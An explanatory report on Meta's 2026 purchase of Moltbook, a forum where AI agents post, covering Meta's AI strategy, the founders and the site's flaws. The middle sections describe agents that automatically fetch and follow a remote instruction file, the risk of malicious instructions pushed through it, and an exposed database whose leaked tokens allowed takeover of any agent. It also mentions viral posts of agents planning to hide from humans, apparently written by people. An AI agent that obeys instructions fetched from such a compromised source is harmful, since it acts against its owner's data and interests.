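# Why Meta bought Moltbook and how the deal fits its plans for AI agents

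## Meta's AI division and its plans before Moltbook

On March 10, 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, said it had agreed to buy Moltbook, a six-week-old internet forum where AI programs post and reply to one another while people watch. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Moltbook's team would join Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), Meta's AI division. Meta disclosed no price and explained the deal to the press so briefly that Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) looked for "a clue" to the motive in the statement's wording. Most accounts of why Meta wanted the site are therefore interpretation.

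### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. A chatbot may run on the same model, but it only answers messages. If someone wants to take four friends to dinner, a chatbot can suggest restaurants and draft the invitation. An agent with access to the person's calendar, messages and bank card can also find an evening that suits all five, reserve the table, pay the deposit and send the invitations.

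An agent differs from a chatbot in the software around the model. A language model only produces text. In an agent, the surrounding software treats some of that text as commands (open this page, send this message), runs them, and passes the results back to the model, which then writes the next command. This loop continues until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing it. Mistakes are more serious in an agent because it can act on them itself, for example by paying a deposit at the wrong restaurant, while a chatbot's wrong answer does little harm until somebody acts on it.

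By early 2026 most large technology companies wanted to build AI agents. *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026), an Associated Press report published in Fortune, treated the purchase as another sign of the industry's enthusiasm for them. Meta had a particular interest in agents because of how it makes money.

### How Meta earns its money

People use Meta's apps for free, and advertisers pay to appear in them. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201.0 billion for 2025, of which $196.2 billion, or nearly 98%, came from advertising. An average of 3.58 billion people used at least one of the apps each day in December 2025, so advertisers paid roughly $55 a year for each daily user. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reported that the daily audience had grown to 3.64 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

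In 2025 Meta showed 12% more ads and charged an average of 9% more for each, so its advertising revenue rose 22%. Both the number of ads and their price depend on people looking at screens. Meta shows more ads when people spend more time in its apps, and better predictions of what a person might buy let it charge more for each one.

An agent that acts for its user could reduce the first factor, the number of ads shown. Someone shopping for running shoes today may scroll past several sponsored posts. If an agent compares the shops and places the order, nobody sees those posts. If the number of ads shown fell by 10%, Meta would have to raise its average price per ad by about 11% to keep the same ad revenue. The danger is greater if the agent belongs to another company, because that company would learn what the person wants and could decide which sellers to recommend. Meta already lists its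 dependence on phone operating systems it does not control among the risks to its business, and a rival's agent between Meta and its users would create a similar dependence.

The same software could also increase Meta's income. A person who tells an agent to find waterproof shoes for under $100 states directly what Meta's advertising systems otherwise have to infer from likes and clicks. If the agent is Meta's, such requests could make each ad worth more, or Meta could charge sellers for completed sales.

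These were still expectations when Meta bought Moltbook. The company's results showed no damage from agents. In the last quarter of 2025, the number of ads shown rose 18%, faster than over the year as a whole. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that shareholders saw very advanced AI as a way to help the existing business through better products, more use of them and more advertising.

### The founding of Meta Superintelligence Labs

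Meta came to agents with weaker AI models than its competitors. Its main language models were the Llama family, and Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed. Fortune (2025) reported that critics accused Meta of publishing misleadingly high test scores for the model. Meta repeatedly postponed Behemoth, the largest version, and had no "reasoning" model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers) when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba all did. Its assistant, Meta AI, still had more than a billion monthly users, because Meta could place it inside apps that people already used.

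Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, responded by spending money on recruitment. O'Brien (2025) reported in *Meta ramps up AI efforts* that in June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares data used to train AI models, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The shares carried no voting rights. According to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, the deal doubled Scale's valuation from $13.8 billion the year before and gave Meta priority access to Scale's data operations. In *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*, Goldman (2025) called the lab Meta planned to build around Wang a bid for relevance against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

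Meta also tried and failed to buy whole AI companies that year. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, refused to sell his start-up Safe Superintelligence. Disagreements over price and strategy ended Meta's talks with Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and with Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine.

On June 30, 2025, Zuckerberg announced the new division in a staff memo, which Fortune obtained and printed. MSL combined the Llama teams, the AI product teams and the older research group FAIR (Fundamental AI Research) with a new lab for the next generation of models. Wang became chief AI officer and head of MSL. Nat Friedman, who had run the code-hosting service GitHub and then an AI investment firm, joined him to lead work on products and applied research. The memo listed eleven other recruits, seven of whom had worked on OpenAI's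 models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million, but the figure deserves some caution because his company was losing staff to Meta.

Less than two months later Wang reorganised the division. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Restructures AI Group Again in Pursuit of Superintelligence* (2025) reported his memo of August 19, and Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* set out the four groups that resulted:

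- TBD Lab (for "to be determined"), under Wang, trains Meta's largest models.
- FAIR, under Rob Fergus, with Yann LeCun as chief scientist, does longer-term research.
- Products and Applied Research, under Friedman, builds the models into things people use.
- MSL Infra, under Aparna Ramani and Amir Frenkel, runs the chips and data centres.

Capital Brief noted that Friedman shared the product work with Daniel Gross. Before Meta hired him, Gross had run Safe Superintelligence, which Meta had tried and failed to buy.

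The division remained unsettled. Capital Brief described the August change as the latest in a string of restructurings over six months. Meta cut 600 jobs at MSL in October, and LeCun left in November to found his own company. MSL had not released a model of its own when Meta bought Moltbook. Its first, Muse Spark, came out on April 8, 2026. Meta nevertheless forecast in January 2026 that its capital spending would rise from $72 billion in 2025 to between $115 billion and $135 billion in 2026, citing MSL and its core business.

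MSL includes both model researchers and product builders, so the news that Moltbook's founders were joining it doesn't show what kind of work Meta wanted from them.

### "Personal superintelligence"

Zuckerberg set MSL the goal of "personal superintelligence for everyone". Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. He explained what he meant by "personal" in a short signed statement, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, on July 30, 2025.

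Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would give each person an AI to use for their own ends, whereas others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which people would live on a share of the output. He thought the most useful kind would be one that "knows us deeply, understands our goals, and can help us achieve them". He expected people to spend less time in productivity software and more time "creating and connecting", and he expected glasses that see and hear what the wearer does to become the main computing device. He also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released as open source, although it had previously given its Llama models away.

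This plan is vague, but it suits Meta's interests well. Meta runs social apps and sells glasses, and its advertising depends on knowing people well. The glasses were far from paying for themselves. Reality Labs, the Meta unit that makes them and its virtual-reality headsets, lost $19.2 billion in 2025 on revenue of $2.2 billion.

An AI that understands someone's goals and helps to achieve them comes close to a personal agent, which acts for one person across their accounts and tasks, but the statement doesn't use the word "agent". The June memo mentions agents once, in a remark about software that helps Meta improve its own products, and only one of its eleven short biographies refers to a consumer agent, OpenAI's browser-operating program Operator. Neither text mentions agents that interact with other agents, which was the purpose of Moltbook. Meta's stated aims in mid-2025 therefore explain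 why it would want people who could build personal agents, but give much less reason to want a forum for agents. Meta later launched a personal agent, called Muse, in August 2026.

### Buying companies for their people

An acqui-hire is the purchase of a company mainly to employ its staff. Buying the company, rather than hiring people individually, brings a team over together and gives the start-up's investors some return. The buyer often shuts down the product. Meta, then called Facebook, adopted the practice early. By 2011 it had made about 20 such deals in four years and shut down almost all the products, according to Bend Bulletin's *Minds, not products, are reason for startup acquisitions* (2011). Vaughan Smith, who negotiated many of the deals, put the price of an engineer at $500,000 to $1 million.

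Some of these purchases were tiny. Octazen, which made software for importing contacts, had two employees, and Facebook called the deal a "talent acquisition" (Boulton, 2010, *Facebook Shops for Talent to Fight Google, Social Web Competitors*). When Facebook bought Drop.io, a file-sharing service, it hired only the founder, Sam Lessin, and shut the service down.

Outsiders can misread a deal of this sort, as they did when Facebook bought FriendFeed, a service that let people follow their friends' activity across the web, in 2009. Facebook wanted the dozen people who had built it, but industry observers assumed it wanted the service to compete with Twitter. Facebook paid a reported $47 million, or about $4 million per person, and left the service online without improving it. One founder, Bret Taylor, became Facebook's chief technology officer, and another, Paul Buchheit, had left by 2011.

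Zuckerberg described the policy in October 2010 at Startup School, an event for young founders. He said Facebook had never bought a company for the company; "we buy companies to get excellent people". Mattheij's *Mark Zuckerberg* is a transcript of the whole session. In it, Zuckerberg says he wanted former founders because he wanted an entrepreneurial culture, and he thought they would come because each Facebook engineer served more than a million users. He also says their projects at Facebook were not necessarily an extension of their start-up work. SiliconFilter's *Mark Zuckerberg*, a news report on the same talk, confirms the main remark but has him saying that founders often do continue their old work. Going by the transcript, which is the better evidence, a founder's earlier product is a poor guide to what Facebook had in mind for that founder.

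Meta has since made purchases that do not fit this old remark. It bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012, and in 2014 it bought WhatsApp for $19 billion and the headset maker Oculus for $2 billion. It kept and expanded all three products. Based on Meta's record, hiring is still the most likely motive for buying a small start-up at an undisclosed price, but the details of a particular deal could change that estimate.

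In the 2020s AI companies took up a variant, the licence-and-hire deal. The larger company hires a start-up's leaders, and often much of its staff, and pays for a licence to use its technology. The start-up remains a separate legal entity, run by those who stay, and can use the fee to pay back its investors. Such deals appeal to buyers partly because no company changes hands, so competition authorities have less to review. The usual examples are Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI, Amazon's with Adept AI and Google's with Character.AI, all from 2024, and *Meta Befriends Scale AI* likens the Scale investment to them. Meta took a minority stake in Scale rather than a licence, but the effect was similar, as it got Wang and Scale carried on under a new chief executive. At the time, Meta was awaiting judgment in a competition case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission, and its non-voting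 shares gave it no formal control over Scale.

Meta also spent more on ordinary acquisitions. It paid $4.2 billion for businesses and intangible assets in 2025, up from $270 million in 2024. Two voice-AI start-ups, Play AI and WaveForms, joined MSL in the summer. The chip designer Rivos followed in September, and Limitless, which made a wearable recording device, in early December. On December 29, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, its largest purchase of an agent company, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China later forced Meta to undo the deal.

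## How Moltbook worked and what was wrong with it by March 2026

Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026. Matt Schlicht, the chief executive of Octane AI, built it with his own AI agent, which he had named Clawd Clawderberg after Mark Zuckerberg. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, Schlicht described a forum like Reddit where only agents could post directly, and he and the agent soon had a working prototype. People could read the site, but its rules allowed only agents to post, comment and vote. Schlicht said publicly that AI had written all of the code.

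The code can't have been worth much to Meta, because one man and an agent had produced it in days and Meta's engineers could have done the same. Anything of value to a buyer lay in the agents that used the site, the records linking those agents to people, the name, or the founders.

### OpenClaw, the software behind the agents

Most Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program by Peter Steinberger. He first called it Clawdbot, then renamed it Moltbot after Anthropic complained that the name sounded like Claude. Moltbook took its name from Moltbot. Willison (2026) noted in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that at the end of January the program was two months old and had more than 114,000 stars on GitHub (a rough measure of developers' interest).

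OpenClaw runs on the owner's own computer. The owner connects it to a language model and to messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Signal or Discord, then gives it jobs by sending it messages. It can open files and run commands on the computer, and it saves notes in text files, which serve as its memory. DW reported that people used it to manage their calendars and answer messages. Willison mentions an owner whose agent negotiated a car purchase with several dealers by email.

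Owners can extend OpenClaw with "skills", which are written instructions for a new kind of task, sometimes with scripts attached. OpenClaw also has a "heartbeat", a timer that starts the agent at intervals to work through a list of standing tasks without a message from the owner. Moltbook needed only these two features, so an agent used the site through a skill and an entry on its heartbeat list.

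Moltbook owned none of this software. Anyone could use OpenClaw, the agents ran on their owners' computers, and the models came from companies such as Anthropic. OpenAI had hired Steinberger in February. So Meta was buying a site where agents interacted, without the agents or the program that ran them.

### An agent's life on the site

An agent joined Moltbook in five steps:

1. The owner installed OpenClaw, which took some technical skill, and usually gave the agent a simple personality.
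2. The owner sent the agent a link to Moltbook's skill file and told it to follow the instructions there.
3. The agent downloaded the files and registered an account. Moltbook issued it an API token, a secret string that lets a program act as a particular account, much as a password does for a person.
4. The agent sent its owner a "claim" link. The owner then published a post on X to show that the agent was theirs.
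5. The agent added Moltbook to its heartbeat list. From then on it came back by itself to read, post, comment and vote.

Schlicht told NBC News that agents checked the site about every 30 minutes, but the skill file that Willison examined on January 30 set the interval at four hours or more. Agents could also open topic forums called submolts. Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* described one, m/blesstheirhearts, where agents posted affectionate stories about their owners.

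On each scheduled visit, the agent also fetched a fresh instruction file from moltbook.com and followed it. Willison warned that if the site's owner turned dishonest or an attacker broke in, every agent would fetch malicious instructions within hours. Some agents could read their owners' email. A buyer would take over this access to other people's computers and the responsibility for keeping it secure.

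### What a claim proved

Claiming linked an agent's account to somebody who controlled an account on X, which gave other people someone to hold responsible for what the agent did. Claiming was optional, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), a study of the site as a learning community.

Claiming an account did not prove that a machine wrote its posts. Moltbook accepted any correctly formed request with a valid token, and a person could send one as easily as an agent could. Reece Rogers, a journalist at Wired, got in by copying the commands from the agents' instructions and running them himself. Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare* reported that someone had also published a tool on GitHub that let people post without an agent.

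Moltbook responded in February with a reverse CAPTCHA. An ordinary CAPTCHA is a puzzle that people can solve and programs can't. Moltbook's version was a lobster-themed arithmetic problem in deliberately garbled text, with a time limit too short for most people but long enough for a language model. A person could easily get around it by writing the post and having a script pass the puzzle to any chatbot.

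The test's deeper weakness is that even a harder puzzle couldn't show whether the agent or its owner decided what a post said. Solving the puzzle shows that a language model was available when the post went up, but the owner may have dictated every word to a genuine agent, which would pass the test without any trick.

### The exposed database

Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. Supabase gives each customer a public key, which is safe to show to website visitors if the customer has also set rules on which rows of the database each visitor may see. Moltbook's website showed the key, but Schlicht's AI-written code had no such rules. Anyone who found the key in the page's source could read and change the whole database.

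Jameson O'Reilly, a security researcher, found the hole, and 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* broke the story on January 31. Its reporters checked the database for themselves, according to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*. The cloud security company Wiz found the same hole independently, within minutes of starting to look. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* lists what lay open:

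- 1.5 million API tokens, enough to take over every agent on the site
- 35,000 email addresses
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some containing passwords to other services, such as OpenAI keys
- write access to live posts, which Wiz tested by changing one

Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on January 31, and Moltbook closed the last gap at 01:00, a little over three hours later. The repair took four rounds because each of the first three left something open. After the first two, outsiders could still edit any post.

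The stolen-password problem took longer to fix. O'Reilly told Gizmodo that replacing the tokens would lock every agent out, and that Moltbook might have no way to send out new ones. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a study of activity on the site, reports that roughly this happened. The site was offline for about 44 hours and returned on February 3 with every token cancelled, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

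The leaked claim codes may matter more to a buyer than the leaked emails, because the link between agents and people was Moltbook's most distinctive record. O'Reilly said an attacker could have used the codes to claim any of 1.47 million agents that had no verified owner. Neither he nor Wiz described anyone doing so, but outsiders could have tampered with the record for several days.

Wiz also found plans for a larger business. One table held 29,631 email addresses of people who had signed up for early access to a product named "Build Apps for AI Agents", and the names of other tables referred to identity checks and developers' apps. Schlicht evidently wanted other developers to build on Moltbook, but they could not yet do so when Wiz looked.

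### How large the network was

Moltbook's best-known number was the 1.5 million agents advertised on its home page. In the same database, Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner.

O'Reilly found that owners had verified only a little over 16,000 agents, about one for each of the 17,000 owners in the database, so the average of 88 agents per owner does not mean that each person ran that many. Nearly all the other accounts had no confirmed owner. Registration had no limits, so a short script could create any number of accounts. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Gal Nagli of Wiz told the Associated Press he had directed his own agent to register a million. The home page showed 1.6 million agents that week. If that count included all of Nagli's, they made up more than 60% of the network.

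A registered account also may never have been used. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, collected the posts and comments from the first three and a half days and found 6,159 agents that had written at least one. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers more than 4 million posts, later found about 185,000 active agents.

| Measure | Period (2026) | Number | Source |
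|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents on the home page | January 30 | 32,912 | Willison |
| Registered agents on the home page | About February 1 | 1.5 million | Wiz |
| Human owners in the database | About February 1 | 17,000 | Wiz |
| Agents with a verified owner | About February 1 | 16,000 | Gizmodo |
| Agents that posted or commented | First 3.5 days | 6,159 | Holtz |
| Agents that posted or commented | 14 days to about February 10 | 55,932 | Li |
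| Active agents | Up to some point in February | 185,000 | *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* |
| Registered agents on the home page | February | 2.8 million | *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* |

The 185,000 active agents were about one in fifteen of the 2.8 million registered. The ratio is rough because the two counts come from different days, but any plausible correction would still leave far more registered agents than active ones.

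Meta did not need Moltbook for its audience. Meta's apps had about 210,000 daily users for each of the 17,000 Moltbook owners counted in the site's first week, though the number of owners had probably grown by March.

### Who wrote the posts

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents seemed to discuss their own consciousness, start a religion ("Crustafarianism") or plan to hide from people. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, shared a post calling for private spaces where humans could not watch, and called the site "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent". MIT Technology Review later found that a person pretending to be a bot had written that post, according to Business Today's *Moltbook wasn't AI talking to itself* (2026). The Verge linked several prominent Moltbook accounts to people with something to promote. Platformer reported that other popular screenshots were also fake, including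 one of an agent publishing its owner's credit card details.

Cobus Greyling of the software company Kore.ai went further, telling MIT Technology Review that "nothing happens without explicit human direction" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *On Moltbook*). This is true of setting up an agent but overstates the owner's role afterwards. Once Moltbook is on the heartbeat list, an agent can post for weeks without hearing from its owner.

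There is also good evidence that machines wrote much of the ordinary content. The blogger Scott Alexander connected his own agent, and its comments resembled the rest. His Astral Codex Ten post *Best Of Moltbook* argued that comments arrived too fast for people to have typed them all, but warned that a person might have started any particularly interesting post. The strange subject matter doesn't point to human authors. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School told the Associated Press that models are trained on Reddit posts and have learned a lot of science fiction about AI, so an agent sent to a forum will tend to write Reddit comments full of AI clichés.

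Li tried to measure how much people steered the agents. An agent that runs on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while one prompted by a person should post less regularly. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Li classed accounts with a result under 0.5 as autonomous and treated a result over 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3% were under 0.5, 54.8% were over 1.0, and 29.9% were in between.

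Li also traced six viral themes, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans, to their first posts. None began with an account in the autonomous group. Li classified four as human-driven and one as mixed. The sixth, agents' habit of writing about "my human", came from Moltbook's own skill file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

These percentages are less precise than they look, and Li's figure for autonomous agents is probably too low. If an agent visits at perfectly regular intervals and posts at random on a share *p* of its visits, Li's measure equals √(1 − *p*), which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three visits in four. An agent that posts on half its visits would score about 0.7 and not be counted as autonomous, even though no human had intervened. The score could be higher still if the agent runs on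 a laptop that its owner switches off at night.

Li's main check on the method was the 44-hour shutdown. In the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which fits the idea that attentive owners reconnected their agents first. But over the next few days, the share of regular posters rose to 47.9%, from 9.2% before the shutdown. Li says this happened because agents on timers did not need reconnecting, which contradicts the explanation for the first result.

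Software probably wrote most of the content on Moltbook, but people likely had a hand in most of what made it famous. If Meta had read the coverage, it could not have bought the site as proof that agents form societies by themselves.

### How much the agents interacted

A buyer interested in agents that deal with one another would care more about whether posts led to conversations than about who wrote them. Conversations were rare on Moltbook. In Holtz's sample of 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments, nearly every post drew a comment, typically within 24 seconds, but 93.5% of the comments got no reply. The deepest thread was five replies deep, while Reddit threads often reach ten or more when a conversation develops.

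Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of the messages Holtz collected, and seven templates accounted for 16.1%. Two of those templates advertised the same joke cryptocurrency.

Holtz also found that when one agent had replied to another, the second had replied to the first in about 20% of cases, compared with 30% to 70% on some human networks. Li found a rate of only 1.09%. Li counted only comments on posts, not replies to comments, and covered a longer period, which may explain part of the gap.

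*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* is more favourable and reports many of the statistical regularities of human communities in a much larger sample. Holtz also found some of these, such as short chains of contact between any two agents and a few accounts that produced most of the activity. But such patterns also arise in networks where nobody holds a conversation, so they do little to outweigh the evidence of the missing replies.

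Spam distorted the totals further. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of the comments in Li's analysis, almost all of them on February 5. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between them was 12 seconds, which suggests a coordinated operation.

Willison found some agents sharing useful instructions in m/todayilearned. One explained how it had learned to operate its owner's Android phone from another computer. An agent that reads such a post can use it immediately, which suggests what a better-run network might offer.

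However, most of the early agents stopped posting. Li identified 629 accounts that looked autonomous in the first part of the study, and 474 of them, about 75%, posted nothing in the rest of the two weeks. Some owners may not have bothered to reconnect their agents after the shutdown.

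## The deal of March 2026 and the reason Meta gave

The news site Axios first reported the deal on March 10, 2026, and Meta confirmed it the same day. Slashdot's *Meta Acquires Moltbook, the Social Network For AI Agents* reprints much of the Axios article. Meta told Axios that it expected the deal to close in mid-March and that Moltbook's founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, would start at MSL on March 16. On March 10 Meta had only agreed to buy the site, as Bloomberg Government and SiliconANGLE's *Meta Platforms buys Moltbook, the bizarre and fascinating social network* (2026) reported, though many headlines presented the purchase as complete.

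Meta did not disclose the financial terms, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026). Listed companies generally have to publish the terms of a purchase large enough to matter to their investors, so the price was probably small compared with Meta's $201 billion of annual revenue, though that still leaves a very wide range of possible prices.

### Whether the deal closed on time

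Meta does not appear to have announced that the deal has closed. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* says the founders started at Meta on March 16, but Axios had given that date in advance, and TechRadar may have repeated it.

A change to Moltbook's terms of service is better evidence of when the deal closed. Digital Today, citing a Business Insider report of March 16, wrote that Moltbook had revised the terms a few days after the purchase. The new terms made people fully responsible for what their agents did, denied agents any legal rights and set a minimum age of 13. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* attributes the revision to Meta. A buyer doesn't normally rewrite a site's terms before it owns the site, so the deal had probably closed by about March 16. But Moltbook could have made the change itself to prepare for the sale.

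### The seller

The law firm Goodwin (2026) announced that it had advised Octane AI, the founders' existing company, on Meta's acquisition of Moltbook. This suggests that Octane AI owned Moltbook and sold it as a single product. Goodwin described Octane AI as an operating business with staff in seven countries and venture capital backers including General Catalyst and Javelin Venture Partners. Neither Goodwin nor Meta mentioned any of those staff moving to Meta.

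This arrangement is a little unusual for an acqui-hire, in which the buyer normally takes over the whole start-up. Meta could have hired the two founders without buying anything, but buying Moltbook also gave it whatever rights Octane AI held in the site's name, code and records. Meta may equally have bought the site to compensate Octane AI's outside investors, who would expect something in return for losing both founders and a famous product.

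Schlicht had alternatives to selling. In early February, about five weeks before he sold Moltbook, he told TBPN, a live technology talk show, that investors were calling him nonstop. He wanted to expand the team and was in no hurry to make money from the site. He also hoped that Y Combinator, the best-known training programme for start-ups, would encourage founders to build companies on top of Moltbook.

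### The founders

Schlicht has spent most of his career on products meant to spread quickly online. In 2007, he used Ustream, an early live-video service, to broadcast someone playing the video game Halo 3 for 72 hours, and the audience crashed the site, according to *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He moved to Silicon Valley in 2008, aged 19, and started as an intern at Ustream. He then went through Y Combinator with a company that helped celebrities attract attention. By his own account on TBPN, it went viral, made no money and shut down. According to his Total Retail author biography, *Matt Schlicht*, he also helped the rapper Lil Wayne reach 30 million fans online and founded Chatbots Magazine, a publication about bots and AI.

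Parr was a technology journalist who co-edited the news site Mashable and wrote a column for CNET. In 2015 he published *Captivology*, a book about how to capture people's attention. As a student in 2006, he started a campaign against Facebook's News Feed, which Andrew Bosworth, now Meta's chief technology officer, had built. Parr and Schlicht began investing together in 2012 through a fund that coached start-ups on publicity and celebrity partnerships. They later set up a second fund for AI companies.

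They announced Octane AI in 2016. Its first product let celebrities and companies, including 50 Cent and Aerosmith, run chatbots in Facebook Messenger. Schlicht told TBPN that the idea failed because large language models did not exist yet, so the bots were "really, really stupid". Octane AI turned to online shops instead. Lichtenberg writes that by 2026 it sold quizzes that recommend products to shoppers and an assistant that answers their questions and guides them through a store.

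The founders had about ten years' experience of software that talks to customers on behalf of a business, starting on Meta's own messaging service. That experience fits product work more naturally than model training, which is MSL's best-known work. Neither founder has a background in AI research, so Meta is unlikely to have wanted them for training models.

Parr's contribution to Moltbook itself is less clear. Goodwin names both men as its creators, and most news reports call them co-founders, but Ars Technica calls Schlicht the creator and Parr his business partner. When Schlicht told TBPN how he built the site over a weekend, he described only himself and his agent.

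### Meta's statement to the press

A Meta spokesperson gave reporters a two-sentence statement, which The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* printed in full. In the first sentence, Meta said the founders' arrival at MSL opens up "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses". The statement did not mention a forum, a social network or any plan for the site.

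*Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026) quotes Meta as praising the platform for "novel ideas". In the versions printed by The Next Web and Ars Technica, Meta instead called the team's approach to connecting agents "a novel step". The Associated Press report in Fortune uses "novel ideas" as a paraphrase, outside quotation marks. Sobhan drew on the Associated Press, so the paraphrase probably became a quotation in the retelling.

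The phrase "people and businesses" covers both personal agents and business agents, though Meta promised neither. The mention of businesses is more informative, because Zuckerberg's 2025 statement on personal superintelligence was about an AI for each individual. Octane AI's customers were also businesses. Meta did not say whether a person's agent would deal directly with a company's agent, whether agents running on other companies' software could take part, or who would pay.

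The "always-on directory" is the only part of the statement that is specific to Moltbook. A directory lets agents find and reach each other, and Moltbook had the beginnings of one. Its agents had public profiles, which visitors could sort by number of followers, and could send each other private messages.

"Always-on" fits Moltbook less well. The website normally ran around the clock, but the agents visited only at intervals, so an agent with an urgent question for another might have waited hours for an answer. That delay is tolerable on a forum but would be a serious flaw in a service for tasks such as booking a table for the same evening. Meta may have meant only that the directory was always available. It praised the founders' "approach" but did not promise to build a directory, keep Moltbook's, or admit other companies' agents to one.

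Meta came closest to a promise at the end of its statement, where it looked forward to bringing "secure agentic experiences" to everyone ("agentic" means that agents do the work). Moltbook had left its database open to strangers less than six weeks earlier, so "secure" makes sense only as a description of what Meta intended to build. "Everyone" suggests a product for Meta's ordinary users, most of whom could not install OpenClaw. "Experiences" could mean almost anything, from a shopping assistant to a button in WhatsApp, and Meta gave no date.

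### The internal post

Vishal Shah, a Meta vice-president, gave staff a fuller explanation in an internal post that Axios saw. The Decoder and TechRadar quote the same passage and credit Axios, so Axios is the only source for it.

Shah wrote that the Moltbook team had given agents a way to verify their identity and connect with one another on their humans' behalf, which he called "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". He also credited the team with new ways for agents to interact, share content and coordinate complex tasks. According to Axios, he told staff that existing customers could keep using Moltbook temporarily.

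In its press statement, Meta mentioned only connecting agents, but Shah also described a registry that links agents to their owners. An agent could use such a registry to find other agents, as it could with a plain directory, and also to find out which person is responsible if another agent breaks an agreement or leaks private information. Meta's revised terms of service make the owner responsible, which is hard to enforce unless the site knows who the owner is.

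Schlicht had already had a similar idea. When the hosts of TBPN asked about upcoming features, he named a central identity for agents, modelled on the Facebook login that people use to sign in to other companies' websites and apps. An agent would use its Moltbook identity on other developers' services, and those developers would get access to Moltbook's audience in return. Facebook had used the same exchange to make itself useful far beyond its own site, so Meta's managers would have understood the plan easily.

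In early February Schlicht described agent identity as a future feature, but in March Shah wrote as if the registry existed. Moltbook may have built part of it in between. But few agents had a verified owner in early February, and on June 6, almost three months after the deal, the site's counter showed 206,839 verified agents out of 2,895,874, or about 7%. Those agents were tied only to an account on X. Shah's sentence describes the design fairly but overstates what Moltbook had achieved. His remark about coordinating complex tasks has even less support, given how few comments on the site got a reply.

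Shah's post told colleagues that Moltbook's users could stay "temporarily", which suggests that Meta did not want the forum for its own sake. He gave no end date, however, and Meta may not have decided yet.

Shah's internal post is the best available evidence of how Meta justified the purchase, but he had good reason to make the deal sound sensible. He was introducing it to colleagues, and managers at a company as closely watched as Meta know that such posts leak. He could have written much the same post if Meta had mainly wanted the founders.

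### Bosworth's lack of interest

Bosworth, another senior manager, had been much less enthusiastic a few weeks earlier. In a question-and-answer session on Instagram in February, he said he did not find Moltbook "particularly interesting". Firstpost's *Meta takes over Moltbook, the viral social media website for AI chatbots* (2026) paraphrases him as saying he was not surprised that agents sounded like people, because developers train the underlying models on enormous amounts of human writing. He was more interested in the people who sneaked onto the site and posed as bots.

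Bosworth did have an interest in agents in general. According to his Meta biography, *Andrew ‘Boz’ Bosworth*, besides running Reality Labs he leads a group that uses agents to change how Meta itself works.

Bosworth's remark is compatible with Shah's post because he was talking about what the agents wrote, while Shah and the press statement praised the system that connected them. Someone can find the conversations dull and still think that agents will need a way to find and identify each other. Bosworth's favourite part of the story, people posing as bots, even supports Shah's point, because it was possible only where nobody reliably checked who was posting. Moltbook had exposed that problem very publicly but had not solved it.

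The two men may also have simply disagreed. The founders joined MSL under Alexandr Wang, and The Next Web mentions reports that Wang had clashed with Bosworth and Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, over the direction of its AI work. Those reports do not link the quarrel to Moltbook, and nothing public shows that Bosworth had a say in the purchase. If talks had already begun in February, Bosworth also had good reason not to sound keen in public. If they had not, he was giving a casual opinion about a website in the news.

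The first explanation seems the most likely, since it requires no hidden quarrel or secret talks and fits what each man talked about. On that reading, Bosworth's answer is some evidence that the agents' conversations had not captivated all of Meta's leadership, but it has little bearing on whether Meta wanted the founders or their plan for a registry.

### What Meta has not disclosed

Neither Meta nor the founders have made public:

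- the price, or how much of it depended on the founders staying at Meta
- the exact date on which the deal closed
- what Meta bought from Octane AI: the name, the code, the user records, or a separate company that held them
- which of MSL's groups the founders joined and what Meta hired them to build
- who at Meta proposed the purchase, when the talks began, and whether anyone else made an offer

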